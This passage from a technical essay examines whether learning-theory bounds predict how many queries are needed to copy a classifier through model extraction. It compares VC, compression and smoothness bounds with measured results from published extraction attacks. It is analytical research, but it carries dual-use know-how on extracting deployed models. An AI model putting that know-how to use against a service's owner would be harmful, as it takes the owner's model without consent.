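The VC dimension doesn't help predict the accuracy of substitute models. Zhu and Nowak cite bounds that put the VC dimension of networks with W weights in L layers between the order of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. For a million weights in 28 layers, that is hundreds of millions, ignoring constants and treating the network as fully connected. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

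Researchers still apply similar capacity bounds to extraction. *MISLEADER* (2025) bounds the gap for a copy using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. The paper emphasizes that the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many queries halve the bound. But large networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the bound starts too high for a few halvings to help.

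### What 4,000 labels can determine

The CIFAR-10 target that Jagielski and colleagues copied was a WideResNet-28-2, which has about 1.5 million weights. No learner can identify those weights from 4,000 hard labels. A hard label over ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so 4,000 of them carry at most about 13,300 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. Specifying each weight to a single binary digit would take at least 450,000 labels. Reordering the neurons gives equivalent networks, so the learner doesn't need to recover their order, but this saves far too few bits to close the gap.

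A copy can still be very accurate without matching the target's weights. In the earlier example with ten clusters, ten labels carrying only 33 bits were enough for a perfect copy, however many weights the target had.

Real classifiers have similar regularities. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pretrained copy made with 1,000 hard labels agreed with its target on 82.5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the target's labels for those images were arbitrary, reproducing them this closely would take about 21,000 bits, by the same covering argument as for linear classifiers. The 1,000 answers carried at most 3,322 bits. The copy's pretraining and the regularities of photographs must have supplied the rest.

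Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a setting that shows how little a copy has to store about its target. Alice and Bob both have the training images, the network's starting weights and the training program, but only Alice has the labels. Once she sends them, Bob can run the program and get exactly the same trained network, provided that training is deterministic. A network with 1.5 million 32-bit weights fills six megabytes, but Alice's message for 4,000 labels takes at most 1.7 kilobytes.

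However, this short description doesn't give a useful bound. If F contains one network for every possible set of 4,000 labels, ln |F| is about 9,210, and the limit on the gap is 1.07. The learner would also have to fix F before drawing its inputs. More queries don't help, because ln |F| grows in proportion to n. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 4,000 answers, the copy's description would have to be no more than about 111 bits, or 14 bytes.

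Probability scores can carry more information than hard labels. With ten classes, nine of the probabilities determine the tenth, so an answer in 32-bit numbers carries up to 288 bits. This raises the limit for 4,000 answers from 13,300 bits to 1.15 million, which is still less than one bit per weight. Jagielski and colleagues list their training-based attack among those that receive probabilities, so it may have received more information than the hard-label limit allows.

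### Which error the bound limits

As Chandrasekaran and colleagues note, bounds for query synthesis usually limit geometric error or the share of all possible inputs that the substitute gets wrong. Experimenters instead test the substitute on photographs or text from the target's task.

If a learner queries random inputs from the task's distribution, the bounds for random examples limit how often the copy disagrees with the target on that distribution. This disagreement rate is one minus the copy's fidelity. The bounds also limit the copy's error rate on the task, because the copy can be wrong only where the target is wrong or where the two disagree.

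This works only if the queries and the test inputs come from the same source and the researchers measure fidelity as well as accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use a model's explanations, adds that a copy of a decision tree can have high fidelity on natural inputs and still miss branches that those inputs never reach.

### Hard targets and trained ones

The network that took four billion queries to copy had only 13 hidden neurons, so a class of modest size can contain networks that are extremely hard to copy. The question is whether ordinary training produces networks like these.

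Lotfi and colleagues tested how regular trained networks are by compressing them. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. Both had short descriptions, and the convolutional network's was shorter, but shuffling the pixels removed that advantage. When they shuffled the labels instead, neither network had a short description that fitted the data, and every error bound they calculated was 100%.

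A network that has memorized shuffled labels belongs to the same class as one that recognizes animals, but it would be far harder to copy because its label for one training image reveals nothing about its label for the next. A bound that covers both networks must be high enough for the harder one. Linear classifiers vary much less in how hard they are to copy, which helps explain why a worst-case bound came so close to the measured number of queries for the digits.

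Worst-case bounds are still useful as guarantees, because a proof that an algorithm can copy every network in a class covers every trained network in it. A lower bound is much less informative about a particular target, because it shows only that some network in the class is hard to copy. An owner could deliberately build such a network, and Shafran and colleagues took a step toward this by altering classifiers to mislead copiers.

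### Ten copies from the same answers

Training a neural network produces only one of the hypotheses that fit the answers, whereas binary search keeps track of all of them. To find out how much it matters which one training produces, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same labelled data.

The target was the clothing classifier mentioned earlier, which was about 90% accurate on Fashion-MNIST. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them using small batches of examples in random order. The researchers controlled both sources of randomness and trained ten copies in each of four settings. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which the models agreed.

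| Randomness the copies shared with the target | Test images | Images altered to mislead the target | Uniform random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and batch order | 93.7 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Batch order only | 93.2 | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Starting weights only | 93.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Neither | 93.4 | 67.1 | 60.2 |

Even copies with the target's starting weights and batch order disagreed on 6.3% of the test images. The only remaining difference was in the graphics processors, which don't always carry out the same calculation in the same way. Small rounding differences can grow during training until the networks give different labels.

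Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the target's entire training set couldn't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. This ceiling is somewhat uncertain because they also say they measured agreement among the ten copies. If two copies disagree on 6.6% of inputs, at least one must differ from the target on each of those inputs, so their average fidelity is at most 96.7%. Either way, the ceiling applies to this task and training method. Their CIFAR-10 copy reached 93.99% with 4,000 queries, and a copy of the house-number classifier reached 97.61%.

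If we defend the premise by blaming the copies' differences on what the answers leave undetermined, and not on training, we have to accept that the answers determine very little. Networks flexible enough to fit random labels could fit all the target's answers and still label new images in almost any way. The copies nevertheless agreed on more than 93% of the test images, because training favours some of these networks over others and the target came from the same kind of training. A bound that treats all consistent networks alike leaves out this preference.

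On random inputs, the preference depends much less on what the networks learned from images of clothes, and agreement fell to about 60%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target gave each label. The digit classifier that Pal and colleagues tested labeled 96% of noise images as a 6, so a copy that labeled every image as a 6 would have agreed with it on 96% of them.

### Knowledge from outside the answers

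Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose query synthesis as their model partly because it makes no assumption about what the copier already knows. Experimenters usually give the copier a great deal, such as suitable images or a pretrained network. Three CIFAR-10 copies with broadly similar accuracy show how much this affects the number of queries:

| What the learner had | Queries | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
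| No natural images | about 2 million | 75 |
| Images from the target's training set | 1,000 | 73.5 |
| Pictures from Stable Diffusion, made from the class names | 0 | 80.6 |

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports the copy made without natural images. Jagielski and colleagues made the one that used 1,000 queries, and Shi and colleagues made the one that used none. The networks and the form of the answers varied, but those differences are unlikely to explain a range from zero to two million queries. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class would give the same number of queries for all three learners.

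Prior knowledge makes the class smaller, but the limit on the gap can remain large. Raj and Varma, for example, trained only the 10,000 or so weights in a pretrained transformer's final layer. With 32-bit weights, 11 million answers are then enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, down from 1.1 billion. Raj and Varma used only 5,000 queries, which leaves the limit at 4.7.

### Bounds based on compression

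PAC-Bayes bounds can account for prior knowledge more precisely. In the simplest form, the learner chooses a code for describing networks before it sees any answers, giving shorter descriptions to networks that seem more likely. The bound then replaces ln |F|, which is the same for every network, with the description length of the network that training found.

Lotfi and colleagues look for short descriptions by restricting the training. They move the whole network along a limited number of random directions instead of adjusting every weight separately. They round the distance moved in each direction to one of a few levels and give the common levels shorter codes. For MNIST digits, the description took 0.38 kilobytes. When a network starts from pretrained weights, they count only the bits that describe the change.

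| Task | Error bound from scratch (%) | Data used for pretraining | Error bound with pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | SVHN | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8 | CIFAR-10 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | ImageNet | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | ImageNet | 81.3 |

Each bound holds with 95% confidence. The bounds concern ordinary training, but the same calculation works for copying if the target's answers replace the correct labels. The bound then limits how often the copy disagrees with the target.

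The bounds correctly show that pretraining helps, but they are far above the measured errors. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, copies made with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries were wrong on 9.6% of test images when trained from scratch and 4.7% when pretrained. The corresponding bounds are 58.2% and 35.1%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

The bounds are much weaker for small query budgets. By the simple formula, a description of 0.38 kilobytes limits the gap to 13 percentage points with the 60,000 training images in MNIST, but only to 51 points with 4,000 answers.

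Lotfi and colleagues can also lower the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.6% by training on part of the data first and counting only the changes made to the network after that. They point out that this explains little, because nearly all the learning happens in the first stage. Testing the network from that stage on the rest of the data gives about as good a bound. They also found that their bounds are better for smaller networks, although larger ones usually make fewer errors on new data.

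A compression bound doesn't predict accuracy at a given budget, because you have to train the network before you can measure its description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the same limitation, though it extends the method to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It again counts only the change from a pretrained model.

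*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies a much smaller class, in which the language model stays fixed and the learner chooses only its prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 332 bits to describe. The simple formula limits the gap to 17 percentage points with 4,000 examples but gives no useful limit with 100, so the paper uses more informative priors when examples are scarce.

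Bazinet and colleagues start with two trained models, a large one and a simpler one with a good compression bound. They measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled inputs and add that rate to the simpler model's bound, with an allowance for sampling error. A copier could use the method on a substitute without further queries, because it can run both models itself.

The copier can also check the substitute directly by sending 1,000 new random inputs to both it and the target and counting how often they disagree. With 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement is less than four percentage points above the measured rate. The 1,000 queries to the target cost ten cents at Amazon's 2019 price.

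### Assumptions about smoothness and noise

Zhu and Nowak try to predict the number of labels from properties of the labels. Let η(x) be the probability that the answer to x is 1. They assume η is smooth, with derivatives up to order α that never exceed 1. They also assume near-ties are rare, meaning that the probability of drawing an input whose η(x) is within τ of ½ is at most a constant times τ^β. A larger β means fewer near-ties.

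Their learner queries only the random inputs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, as in the earlier method for infinite classes. To come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, it needs about

θ × (1/ε)^((d + 2α)/(α + αβ))

labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of inputs and θ is the disagreement coefficient.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With α = 2 and β = 1, the exponent is 769, so reaching an ε of 0.1 would take on the order of 10⁷⁶⁹ labels. Zhu and Nowak acknowledge that rates like this don't match practice, where networks can become fairly accurate with few labels.

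Photographs may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If ten numbers were enough to describe each one, the formula would give about 3,200 labels, and if it took twenty, about a million. Unless one measures this dimension separately, one can choose it afterward to make the formula match almost any result.

The definition of smoothness matters even more. Zhu and Nowak also analyse functions that networks with one hidden layer can approximate efficiently, and for these the exponent hardly grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and β = 1, the exponent is almost exactly 2, so reaching an ε of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 labels. Both calculations leave out θ and unknown constants. A copier would need to know a lot about the target's function to tell which estimate is closer.

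The theorem's assumptions also fit a service that draws its label at random from the model's probabilities better than one that always gives the same label to the same input. When the label is fixed for each input, η can only be 0 or 1, so it jumps at the boundary between classes and isn't smooth.

Zhu and Nowak prove a much better rate for a copy that may decline to classify difficult inputs. The number of labels then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but it can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. They show that this exponential growth is unavoidable even when η comes from a single rectified linear unit.

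The theory can therefore predict how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks, but only for a learner that is given the right parameters. Zhu and Nowak assume it is given α and β, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the analysis with the same assumption.

### Extrapolating from smaller budgets

A copier can also measure a substitute's error at two small budgets and extend the trend. A common choice is a power law, error = A/nᵇ, where the two measurements determine A and b. The predictions below apply this method to the task errors of four CIFAR-10 copies. Jagielski and colleagues report the measured errors in the first two rows, and *Attackers Can Do Better* reports the others.

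| Copy | Budgets used for the fit | Budget predicted | Predicted error (%) | Measured error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on queried images only | 250 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| Trained with unlabelled images too | 250 and 1,000 | 4,000 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| SimpleNet from scratch | 1,000 and 5,000 | 45,000 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 1,000 and 5,000 | 45,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

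All four predictions are within three percentage points of the measured error, much closer than any of the bounds. They are all too high, though, so the power law isn't quite the right shape. Unlike a compression bound, the curve predicts the error at a query budget the copier hasn't yet used. But A and b come from experiments, and the curve doesn't explain their values.

The fitted curves also show that the number of queries depends on more than the target. For the copy trained only on queried images, the number of queries grew roughly as 1/ε² to 1/ε^2.5, where ε is the task error. With unlabelled images, it grew roughly as 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε^5.6. The target was the same in both cases, so its smoothness can't explain the difference. Using unlabelled images had already removed most of the errors that would otherwise have taken a few hundred labels to correct.

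Yang and colleagues summarize a learning curve in one number. They train a network on a first block of labels, measure how well it predicts the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. A label counts as one bit if the network gave it a probability of ½, and as two bits if the probability was ¼.

Suppose the first 1,000 of 4,000 ten-class labels count as 3.32 bits each. If a network trained on them gives each remaining label a probability of ½, each of those counts as 1 bit. The total is then about 6,300 bits, compared with 13,300 if every label counted in full. The regret is this total minus the number of bits required to encode the same labels with the final network. That number is close to zero if the final network fits the labels well.

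The researchers calculated the regret for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. Each block serves as a small test set before the network trains on it, which makes the high correlation less surprising. The regret comes from a completed training run, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a larger run.

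Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors from the regret, but the bound they state for deterministic training is vacuous because it never excludes a test error of 100%. Their proof accounts for the information needed to specify which examples are in the training set and which are in the test set. With two training examples and two test examples, there are six equally likely ways to divide them. In the worst case, the network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong, and that division has a probability of 1/6. The bound excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/12, so it does not exclude this one. The same is true for any number of examples.

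Extrapolation can fail when training behaves differently with more queries. In the 2026 benchmark of language-model copies, extending a curve through SeqKD's similarity scores at 100 and 1,000 queries would give about 0.33 at 10,000, but the measured score was 0.139.

A curve fitted to one extraction method's results also predicts another's poorly. *SoK* does not rank methods across papers because the methods compared often differ simultaneously in the precision of the answers, the auxiliary data, the substitute's architecture and the query strategy. It recommends that researchers report fidelity at every stage of the query budget, which would let others test an extrapolation on the same method and data.
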